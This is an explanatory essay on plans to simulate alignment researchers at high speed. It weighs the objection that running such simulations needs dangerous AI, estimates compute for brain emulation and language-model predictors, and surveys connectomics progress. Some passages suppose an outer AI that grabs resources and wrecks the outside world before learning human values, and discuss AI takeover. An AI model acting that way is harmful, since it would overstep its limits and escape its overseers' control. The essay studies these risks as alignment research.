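# Sealed simulations of alignment researchers and the dangerous AI needed to run them

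## What a sealed simulation is and why running one may need dangerous AI

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. The hardest case is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, because people could not check such a system's work in detail and might be unable to stop it if it turned against them. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* says people will have succeeded if they avoid the bad forms of AI takeover, keep access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and get a significant part of those benefits from the superintelligent systems themselves. Researchers disagree sharply about how hard that is. *Foom & Doom 2*, which is towards the pessimistic end, argues that unless there is a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals without caring whether people live or die.

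Breakthroughs take time, and many people in the field think there is little of it. A post on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, says that a definitive solution could easily take many years, but that developers cannot count on waiting that long because governments regulate frontier AI very little, companies compete, and the gains from using powerful AI are immense. The post concludes that researchers should plan to muddle through without a deep understanding. Some other researchers also think time is short, but they look for a way to fit the many years of work inside a computer.

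A sealed simulation is a computation containing researchers who work for a long subjective time. Nothing outside influences it once it starts, and it has one defined output. Subjective time is the time the researchers experience, which equals clock time multiplied by the simulation's speed. At 1,000 times real speed, the researchers experience 500 years in six months of clock time. An "outer AI" is any system outside the simulation that runs it, predicts its result or pursues that result as a goal.

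### What the simulated centuries would buy

Hiring more people does not speed up serial research, in which each step needs the result of the one before. A programme with S years of serial work and P researcher-years of divisible work takes n researchers roughly S + P/n years. As an invented example, if S is 200 and P is 10,000, a hundred researchers need 300 years and ten thousand need 201, and no amount of hiring brings the total below 200. Simulating the researchers at s times real speed divides the whole total by s, including the serial part, so a hundred researchers at 1,000 times real speed would finish in under four months. It is unclear how much of alignment research is serial. If little of it is, recruiting helps nearly as much as simulating, and the case for the simulation weakens.

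*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about a proposal to scan human brains and run them as software before 2040. It opens with the appeal of this idea. People who want the arrival of advanced AI to go well usually think they must either slow AI down or make alignment researchers more productive, and running the same researchers faster looks like another option.

Proponents also hope to free the researchers from the time pressure of the race between AI developers. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reasoned that people living under the threat of catastrophe should focus on avoiding death and delegate what philosophical work they can to "someone on a more relaxed schedule". But the schedule would be more relaxed only inside the simulation. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay on building emulations by learning from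 a person's behaviour and brain data, imagines alignment research at 100 times its present speed and calls this a path forward if people can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research. At that speed, a century of subjective time would take a year in the outside world, and every other developer would keep working during that year unless something stopped them.

The seal keeps out anyone with a stake in the answer. The outer AI may have the largest stake, if its future goals depend on what the researchers conclude. One participant in the discussion beneath *Formalizing value extrapolation* described this as the reverse of the problem of keeping an AI in a box, since here the people are in the box and the AI must stay out. The resulting rule was that the program should take no input and output its result blindly. The seal does not protect the researchers from their own mistakes. They could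 still build a dangerous AI inside the simulation, which the same participant treated as a safety problem for the simulation's design.

### One plan from start to finish

Take a deliberately simple version. An organisation wants 500 years of work from fifty alignment researchers, and wants it in six months.

The organisation first chooses the researchers, and talent is only one consideration. Readers of Christiano's summary wondered how anyone would know that the chosen person was clever enough for the scheme to work. They also imagined that someone shut up for life with a single question might turn resentful, perhaps fall mentally ill after the first ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Another reader thought that building a productive society from scratch while keeping everybody's values from drifting was far too much for one person. A community of fifty eases some of these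 problems, but the organisation still has to decide how its members will live, what library and tools they will have, how they will resolve quarrels, and whether any of them may build AI.

Then it fixes the starting state and begins the computation. After that, it can't send in news, corrections or requests for a progress report, so any error in the starting state goes uncorrected for five centuries.

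The organisation also needs some assurance that the simulated people will do the work the real ones would have done. The word for this is fidelity, and Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, proposed a way to define it. Let D be a real process that would produce valuable and trustworthy information if it ran long enough, here the fifty people working for 500 years, and let S_D be a simulation of D that finishes sooner. The simulation is adequate if, whatever one wanted D for, using S_D instead gives an expected value within some small margin ε of what D would have given:

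E[value of using S_D] ≥ E[value of using D] − ε

The definition does not require the same result, because the brain is almost certainly a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow until two runs no longer match. Errors that all push in the same direction are a greater worry. The example on Arbital, the website that carried Yudkowsky's page, is a slight but systematic mistake in modelling serotonin, a signalling chemical in the brain, that turns the simulated person into a psychopath. Fifty people with the same slight skew might work together for 500 years without ever noticing that anything was wrong.

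While centuries pass inside the simulation, the organisation keeps the machines running and hopes that nobody else builds a dangerous AI before the six months are up. At the end it reads a single output, which in this version is a textbook on how to build aligned AI, with proofs where the subject allows them. Its readers will have to judge the work of people five centuries ahead of them, and the seal prevents them from sending back questions. In more ambitious versions, the output is a mathematical definition of what an AI should aim for, which goes straight to the outer AI without a human reading it first.

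Finally, the organisation's engineers have to build an AI using the textbook's methods before a competitor finishes one built with worse methods.

### The bootstrapping objection

The plan assumes a machine that can simulate fifty people at a thousand times normal speed, or do something equally good. The bootstrapping objection is that such a machine is itself the dangerous AI that the plan was meant to make safe. Transformative AI here means AI that could change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and so could do catastrophic harm if misaligned or misused.

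1. The plan needs a system that can run the sealed simulation or faithfully approximate it.
2. Any such system is transformative AI, or its makers could build transformative AI with the same means.
3. Transformative AI that nobody can yet make safe is the danger the plan was to avert.
4. So the plan comes too late; and if the system is already safe, nobody needs the plan any longer.

One critic made a rough form of this point in a reply to Christiano's summary. The critic wrote that creating an army of simulated researchers makes sense only for people who have very little time but enormous computing power, and doubted that this combination was remotely likely. The critic compared the idea to tackling global warming by first building a city on the moon whose inhabitants would work on the problem.

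The reply to that critic was that an AI told to follow whatever a certain program would output does not have to run the program. It can reason about the likely output, much as a person can predict the result of a long calculation without doing every step. Premise 1 therefore needs the words "or faithfully approximate", because an objection only to running the simulation would not apply to plans that rely on prediction or reasoning.

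Premise 2 contains two separate claims, and a plan that avoids one may still be defeated by the other. The first is that the system itself is dangerous. Yudkowsky comes close to conceding this for the case on his page, since he treats scanning a person and running the simulation as a job for a general AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. The second is that the knowledge and equipment behind the system are dangerous, even if the system is not. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that nobody can make a complete software copy of a brain without first making partial ones, which put dangerous capabilities within reach of AI developers. If so, sealing the finished simulation does little good, because the danger lies in what other people have learnt from the work. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* mentions a crash programme to emulate brains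 as a plausible route to a good future, provided that emulation is not too hard to achieve in the time available and that the programme does not speed up hard-to-align AI too much. A defender of the plan has to show that both conditions can hold.

Premise 3 does not depend on the outer AI having bad goals. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger comes from the power superintelligence would provide and from lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not a system escapes control. On that view, an outer AI that obeys its owners perfectly is still a serious hazard, because the owners, or whoever steals it, may use it for something other than simulating alignment researchers.

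In step 4, the answer comes "too late" because the powerful system has to exist and operate before the researchers have finished, so it runs the whole simulation without their answer. In the discussion of Christiano's idea, one participant warned that an AI that will learn what people value only at the end of the simulation has no moral guidance until then, and might wreck the outside world while gathering the resources to finish. The other claim in step 4, that a safe outer AI makes the plan pointless, assumes that making an AI safe enough for this one job is as hard as making it safe in general.

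### Three ways of getting the simulation

Premise 2 covers any system that could do the job, so a single exception would refute it. People have proposed three quite different ways to meet premise 1, and the objection applies to them at different points.

The most literal route is brain emulation, software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The outer AI can then be little more than a program that keeps the emulations running and lets nothing in. Participants in the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* thought that a copy of a human might plausibly come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model. The objection to this route has to be that the technology might help someone build a dangerous brain-like AI, or that it might arrive after transformative AI, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI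 transition?* predicts.

A learned predictor, by contrast, is a model trained on data to output what people would write or do, without copying their brains. Jermyn's "Patient Research" proposal, in *Conditioning Generative Models*, uses a language model to produce the textbook that a civilisation would have written after two thousand years of careful work. No researcher lives through those years, and the simulation may be just a very good guess about how they would have ended. Here the predictor is the outer AI, and the worry is the first claim in premise 2, since a model that can write down discoveries nobody has made yet may already be transformative.

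Developers could also give an AI a formal goal, which is a goal written as a mathematical expression. In this case, the expression's value would depend on the simulation's result. Christiano (2012) specified such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, but said he did not think it was an adequate solution. Anyone who defends this approach concedes premise 2, because the outer AI is a powerful agent by design. The argument then moves to premise 3 and depends on whether anyone knows how to make an AI pursue such a goal, and whether the AI would behave tolerably before it knew the simulation's result.

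So a verdict on one route does not carry over to the others, and the objection has to be tested on each.

### The order in which to ask the questions

Anyone judging such a plan should first find out which route it takes and exactly what the outer AI would be. Proposals can be vague about both, and the word "simulation" can mean either a copied brain or a predicted textbook.

The next question is how much computing power the plan needs, which depends on how many researchers it simulates, for how many subjective years, at what speed and with what fidelity. This is the easiest way to rule a plan out, because a plan fails if it needs more computing power than anyone will have before transformative AI arrives, however good its researchers are. If enough computing power will be available, the judge can ask whether the rest of the technology for that route could be ready by then, and whether developing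 it would bring transformative AI closer.

The outer AI's danger, both in itself and in the hands of others, is worth assessing only then. If the AI would be dangerous, the plan may still work, but only if people can make it safe enough for this one task with less knowledge than full alignment requires. A judge who finds that the task requires at least as much knowledge can stop evaluating the plan.

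The judge must still compare a plan that gets this far with the alternative, iterative alignment, which means making each generation of AI safe by training, testing and correcting it with help from the previous generation. The first comparison is on feasibility, including whether the simulated researchers would stay sane and productive and whether anyone outside could check their work. The second is on which plan could be ready in time.

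## How much computation a simulated research community would take

A community of 1,000 researchers working for 1,000 subjective years would do a million researcher-years of work, forty times as much as the fifty-person plan above. Readers can scale the results to fit another plan by multiplying.

Engineers measure the size of a computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Engineers measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s (a thousand trillion operations a second) finishes a job of 10^20 FLOP in a little over a day.

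### The cost of emulated brains

For brain emulation, the total is the number of researchers, times the seconds each one lives through, times the FLOP/s that one brain needs. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, and all of them count, because an emulated brain presumably has to sleep as well as work. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain:

1,000 researchers × 1,000 years × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10^28 FLOP

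The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 assumes roughly 1 to 100 operations for each signal that crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons. He asked readers to treat all these numbers as tentative, since neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain processes information.

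Carlsmith's figure may be too low for this purpose. He estimated the computation needed to match the brain's performance, which a system could do without resembling any particular person. An emulation has to reproduce a specific researcher, including her memories and judgement, and that may require far more detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, estimated the processing needed at several levels of detail. The totals below multiply their figures by a million researcher-years. The last column compares each total with Colossus 2, the largest data centre of 2026 by computing power, running at its theoretical peak.

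| What the emulation models | FLOP/s per brain | Total FLOP | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 3 × 10^28 | 5.5 months |
| Individual neurons, in simplified form | 10^18 | 3 × 10^31 | 450 years |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 3 × 10^35 | 4.5 million years |
| The same parts, with their chemistry | 10^25 | 3 × 10^38 | 4.5 billion years |

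The roadmap continues down to single molecules, at 10^43 FLOP/s per brain, which is far beyond any computer that anyone has proposed building.

The row with the lowest estimate matches Carlsmith's central figure, partly by coincidence. That row describes a model of a hundred million groups of neurons rather than individual neurons, and it would be surprising if that were enough to preserve a person's expertise. According to AI Impacts (2015), which collects such estimates, the workshop participants thought 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 the most plausible levels. So 3 × 10^28 FLOP is a reasonable estimate for a thousand minds that can do human work, but closer to a minimum for a thousand copied people.

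The roadmap's figures are rough by its own account. Its inputs for the simplified-neuron model (10^15 connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10^19, but the table gives 10^18. AI Impacts used a different method, based on how fast the brain passes signals around, and got between about 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that rate, simulating the community would take 3 × 10^29 to 10^31 FLOP.

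Errors of ten or thirty times matter much less than the choice of how much detail to emulate. Moving from the first row to the last multiplies the computation required by ten billion. Halving the community only halves it, and simulating only working hours, if that were possible, would reduce it by a factor of about four. An estimate for an emulation plan that doesn't specify the level of detail therefore omits the most important number.

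### The cost of predicted researchers

A learned predictor such as a language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The computation needed to simulate a researcher is the number of tokens times the computation per token.

Suppose that each researcher works 2,000 hours a year and thinks at 3 tokens a second, about the pace of ordinary speech. That makes 22 million tokens a year, or 2 × 10^13 for the whole community. Suppose also that the model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Models perform roughly two operations per token for each parameter they use (the parameters are the numbers a model learns in training), so this corresponds to a model using 100 billion parameters at a time. The total is:

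10^6 researcher-years × 7.2 × 10^6 working seconds × 3 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 7,000 times less computation than the least demanding emulation needs. A factor of four comes from counting only working hours. The remaining factor of about 1,700 comes from the difference between running three tokens a second through this model, which takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and the 10^15 FLOP/s needed for the brain.

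Several of these assumptions make the predictor's computation look too low. Speech is a poor record of thought, since a researcher may reject twenty sentences before speaking a good one. If the model has to write out its reasoning, read colleagues' papers and throw away most of its drafts, it could easily process 100 tokens for every one counted here. Simulating a better researcher might also take a model ten times as large. Together these changes raise the total to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still a seventh of the total for the emulation that needs the least computation.

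The computation needed for memory is harder to estimate. The calculation ignores the work of consulting earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer, and a single researcher would produce 22 billion tokens over 1,000 years. The model would need some way to summarise its past or learn from it. The total also excludes training the model. However, a predictor that could skip the intermediate years and write only the final textbook might need much less computation.

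These estimates assume that the tokens are good enough. A weak model would produce a million researcher-years of weak text with the same amount of computation. The formula leaves out fidelity, whereas the emulation table includes it indirectly, as the level of detail.

### Comparison with the computers of 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 model, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) quoted that figure in September 2025, and developers may well have exceeded it since without publishing enough for anyone to confirm it.

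The least demanding emulation of the community would take about sixty times as much computation as training Grok 4. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds they have since 2020, a single run would reach that size in 2028. Simulating the community with a predictor would, on the favourable assumptions, take less than 1% of Grok 4's training compute, or about a fifth of GPT-4's, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. So running a good enough predictor would probably take little computation compared with training it.

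How long this would take depends on the speed of the data centre. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest by computing power, equivalent to 1,112,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the speed of one H100 as 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s when it works with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. Multiplying the two gives 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole data centre.

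At that speed, Colossus 2 could simulate the million researcher-years in five and a half months if each brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s. No real job keeps every chip busy, though, and at an assumed 40% of peak the same work would take about fourteen months. If the brain model needs 16-bit numbers, that time roughly doubles. Simulating the predicted community would take 33 minutes at peak, or about three weeks under the less favourable assumptions.

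Simulating 1,000 years in one year requires a speed-up of 1,000. For 1,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, that takes 10^21 FLOP/s sustained for a year, or 45% of Colossus 2's peak. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of another large site, at New Carlisle in Indiana, at $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about $50,000 each. At that price, enough chips to supply 10^21 FLOP/s would cost about $25 billion if they always ran at peak. The fifty-person plan, also at 1,000 times real speed, would need a twentieth as many chips.

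At the next level of detail up, which takes 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, Colossus 2 could run the thousand researchers at only about twice real speed. Finishing in a year would take 455 such centres. With today's chips, those centres would draw about 430 gigawatts, over 500 times the average demand of San Diego. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gave a world total for January 2026 that equals only about fourteen Colossus 2s.

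Data centres are growing fast, though. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, by late 2031 one site could run the simplified-neuron version in a year, and by about 2039 it could do the same for the version with electrical activity inside each neuron. Those dates are probably too early. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for January 2028 has 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which implies a doubling time of about ten months from mid-2026. Power supplies would also have to grow enormously after that.

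### Why enough FLOP/s may still be too slow

Dividing a total by a machine's peak speed assumes that the machine can spread the work evenly over all its chips. Serial research fits that assumption poorly, because each token the model writes depends on the ones before. To predict 1,000 years of one researcher's work in a single year, the model has to write about 700 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, the job takes nearly seven years, no matter how many other chips are available. The 33 minutes measures only the total computation, and a simulation with this much serial work could not finish in anywhere near that time.

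Emulations have a similar problem. The simplified-neuron model updates 1,000 times per second of subjective time, so at 1,000 times real speed each update must finish within a microsecond. One brain at that speed would occupy half a million H100s, and a signal between them could travel at most 300 metres per update. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that small simulations can run faster until communication between processors limits their speed. Most of the neural simulations they reviewed ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, which they attributed more to research practice than to any inherent limit.

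Memory may run out before processing power does. The roadmap gives 8,000 terabytes for one brain at the simplified-neuron level. If every H100-equivalent comes with 80 gigabytes of fast memory, as the original H100 does, Colossus 2 has about 90,000 terabytes and could hold eleven such brains at once, though it has enough FLOP/s for more than two thousand. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of about the brain's size on 27 processors. He lacked the memory to store its connections, so the program generated them again each time it needed them, and one second of activity took 50 days to simulate. This method wouldn't work for copying a person, because the emulation has to keep that person's own connections. Predicted researchers have a large advantage in memory, because a thousand of them can share one copy of the model.

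A sealed simulation would need most of Colossus 2, without interruption, for a year or more, so it matters who else uses the machine. Epoch AI lists three companies as users, and cautions in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that a whole site does not necessarily serve a single training run.

### Surroundings and experiments

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a simulated body takes about 10^14 FLOP/s and that surroundings that convince all the senses take several times that. They called the surroundings a minuscule part of the total, which is true if each brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s or more, but not if it takes 10^15. In that case, assuming 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s for body and surroundings together, the two add 60% to the computation needed and bring the thousandfold community up to 73% of Colossus 2's peak.

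An organisation could save most of this computation by housing the researchers in something like a video game. The roadmap accepts that for testing, but suggests that people might find it confining and that convincing surroundings may matter for their long-term mental well-being. That concern applies here because the plan covers a thousand years. Predicted researchers need only text instead of simulated surroundings.

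Experiments take much more computation. Alignment researchers train and test models, and in a sealed simulation every experiment has to run inside, on the same hardware. Giving each researcher a single H100, running continuously in subjective time, would take 6 × 10^28 FLOP over the millennium. That is twice the computation needed to simulate the brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, and about 15,000 times the favourable estimate for predicted researchers. One training run on the scale of Grok 4 every ten subjective years would add another 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

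Today's AI companies use far more computation than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Running at peak for a year, the research share would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP. One subjective year of experiments at OpenAI's rate would therefore take more computation than running all thousand brains for a thousand years.

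Running the simulation faster makes this worse. To researchers running at 1,000 times real speed, a training run that takes three months in real time lasts 250 years. They could hardly have both plenty of time to think and plenty of experiments. A sealed simulation on affordable hardware would therefore mostly produce theory, and anyone who wants the researchers to test their ideas on large models has to budget for those tests first.

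### The argument from shared hardware

According to the second half of premise 2 of the bootstrapping objection, the makers of the simulation could build transformative AI with the same means. The hardware gives this some support. A machine that runs 1,000 researchers at 1,000 times real speed, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, could also run a million human-level AI workers at ordinary speed if someone had software as efficient as the brain. Alternatively, it could complete one training run sixty times the size of Grok 4's in a year.

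The argument is weakest on software. Colossus 2 already has the FLOP/s for this machine, but nobody can emulate a person on it. Carlsmith points out that scientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of a small worm since 1986, but when he wrote his report, they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also warns that his estimates do not imply AI as capable as the brain any time soon, because someone has to create the software, and training a system takes far more computation than using it once. Having the hardware therefore doesn't mean having transformative AI, so the argument can't establish premise 2 by itself.

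The computation required is also a weak reason to oppose the plan, because the hardware exists anyway. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates were using a total of about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An emulation project at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain would add little to what they can already do.

The argument is stronger if emulation needs more detail. At 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, the thousandfold community requires 10^24 FLOP/s, enough for 170 Grok 4 training runs a day. A world that could build this machine for a sealed simulation could also build it to train AI, so the organisation would have to explain why nobody had already used such machines to reach transformative AI.

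A plan that uses a learned predictor includes building the missing software. A model that can write what a thousand good researchers would write in a thousand years is software for human-level research, and its owners could use the same chips to run it on other problems.

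## Whether brain emulations could be ready before general AI

Even with enough computing power, a team would still need an emulated researcher to run. To make one, it would have to preserve and scan a person's brain, reconstruct its wiring, work out how each cell and synapse behaves, run the model, and check the result against the person. No team has completed all of these steps for any animal. If someone completed them for a human before anyone built general AI (often called AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, the bootstrapping objection would be much weaker, because building the emulation would not have required a powerful AI.

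### Many simulated neurons do not make a particular person

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a "simulation". (A sealed simulation, as defined earlier, can contain either.) Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

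Adding neurons doesn't close this gap. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team based its wiring on scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across. Each cube holds nearly two million neurons on average, and the scans cannot show which of them connect, so the team filled in the connections statistically. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that the scanned brain belonged to one of the researchers. The finished model matched that kind of scan fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But a model can match averages over so many neurons while its single neurons behave in almost any way, so there is no reason to expect this one to have the researcher's memories.

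Work on the wiring of actual brains has gone furthest in small animals. The figures below come mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Wiring mapped, down to synapses | Neurons recorded at once | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 (whole body) | About ten complete maps | About half | Crawling in a virtual body, without learning |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80%, too slowly to catch each signal | Single circuits and a few reflexes |
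| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Cells in about a third of the brain | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million | A patch of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | About 100 per probe | 86 billion neurons with guessed wiring |

### From a dead brain to a wiring diagram

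Scanning at this resolution destroys the brain, so a living researcher would have to be willing to die to join the simulated community. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map is called a connectome.

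This process works from beginning to end for the fruit fly. One project mapped a female's brain, which has over 50 million synapses, using 33 person-years of human correction. With Google's help, the research campus HHMI Janelia has since released a map of a male's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons. Google Research announced the map in *A connectomics milestone*.

Mammal brains are much harder to map. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, but by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 of their axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from the cell. The human sample contains about 16,000 cells, and its first release included 104 that had been corrected. Reviewers spent over three and a half hours on each. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, according to *Will whole brain emulation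 matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026.

That bottleneck is easing quickly. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, cuts human correction about eightyfold. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that the correction work for one mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks five years and about $100 million could be enough.

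Estimates of the cost of mapping a human brain differ widely. Schons extrapolates from current prices to about $100 billion for the first connectome. The memo's estimate is similar for electron microscopy but only about $4 billion for expansion microscopy, assuming somebody can combine the fastest existing microscopes with the best tissue preparation. Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to mapping mammal brains, since researchers can image dead tissue for as long as necessary.

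### Working out how the cells behave

A wiring diagram omits much of what determines a neuron's behaviour, such as the strength of its synapses and the chemicals that alter its responses. Researchers normally estimate these values by recording neurons in a living brain. But light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. Researchers building a human emulation would therefore have to infer how cells behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues propose measuring everything in worms, fish and flies, learning how structure predicts behaviour there, and applying those rules to larger brains.

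The best evidence that this could work is a fly model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It covers more than 127,000 neurons and has just one adjustable number, a multiplier for the strength of all synapses. The team set this number so that stimulating the taste cells for sugar produced the right response in a single feeding neuron. They then tested 164 of the model's other predictions against experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct. Wiring alone carried a remarkable amount of information. But the model leaves out most of the chemical signalling that alters a fly's behaviour over longer periods, and its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them.

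It also can't learn, and a sealed simulation would need emulations that can. The memo distinguishes the fast rules by which neurons pass on signals, which scientists understand fairly well, from the slow rules by which synapses change over hours and weeks. Most brain models keep the synapses fixed. According to the memo, an emulation of that kind would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but form no new memories. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* concedes that an emulation without learning might be fairly easy to build and already useful. But it would be of little use for alignment research, because researchers need to remember their earlier results to make much progress over 500 years.

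Finding the slow rules is difficult because imaging a synapse in enough detail destroys it, so nobody can watch the same one change. The memo suggests growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways, and examining each one afterwards. It estimates that a million measurements would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but leaves open how many are needed. Small errors in the rules could matter a great deal, because sleep loss, common medicines and variations in single genes all affect learning or temperament. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after years on a drug, and in a sealed simulation that drift would continue for centuries.

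### Running the model and checking it against the person

Even a perfect model might run too slowly, since its chips have to stay synchronized. For a fairly detailed neuron model, the memo puts the limit at about five times real speed with current connections between chips. At that speed, 500 subjective years would take a century. A simpler neuron model or purpose-built hardware might be faster, but the six-month plan requires a speed two hundred times higher.

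Checking an emulation may be harder than running it, because researchers have no standard tests. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of neural activity, behaviour in a body, and responses to deliberate interference with particular cells. Researchers checking a human emulation would have few neural recordings and could ethically interfere very little with a person's brain cells, so they would depend mainly on behaviour.

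Realistic behaviour can be badly misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The trained network supplied all the skill, and the researchers learned nothing about either animal.

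Some recent announcements have the same weakness. The company Eon Systems says it has linked a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model comes from Shiu and colleagues' paper and that the company had not released the new part, the link to the body. After Janelia released its male fly map, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that the fly in the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single track and hardly used its eyes, and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

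Friends and colleagues could at least interview an emulated person. If they noticed nothing odd over a few weeks, that would be decent evidence about the fast rules and old memories, but weak evidence about the slow rules, which matter most once the simulation is sealed.

### Published forecasts

Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the mouse could cost perhaps ten times as much and take perhaps ten years longer, while the human could take 20 to 50 years longer. His budget for the human emulation is below the $100 billion he estimates for a first human connectome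 at current prices, so he is presumably assuming that prices will fall.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise puts human emulation a few decades away, but it is hardly independent confirmation, since one of the institute's scientists worked on the 2025 report. Eon Systems is far more optimistic and plans to emulate a mouse within two years, though no one has mapped a whole mouse brain. Earlier projects give reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with about €1 billion. According to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

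Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. He gives no date for an emulation that keeps one person's memories and personality. A generic emulation would never have studied alignment, so someone would have to educate it inside the simulation, which would require its learning rules to be right from the beginning.

### The dispute over which comes first

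Most people who have written about this expect AGI to come first. In a discussion of plans that make such a program an AI's goal, one participant said that uploading a person would be the most straightforward way to build the program, but probably can't happen before AGI. The memo agrees with Schons's dates and predicts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, writes that people working on AI risk, himself included, have traditionally considered emulation before AGI desirable but unrealistic.

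Byrnes nevertheless wants connectomics to go faster. A reader's summary beneath his post lists three uses for emulations: they could work on alignment, they could make a ban on AGI easier by doing the jobs AGI would otherwise do, and developers might be able to turn modified emulations into aligned superintelligence. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also want faster mapping, but their reason doesn't depend on emulation. They think the deep-brain circuits behind reward, self-control and sociability could guide the design of AI systems' goals. If they are right, brain mapping could be useful even if AGI arrives decades before the first emulation.

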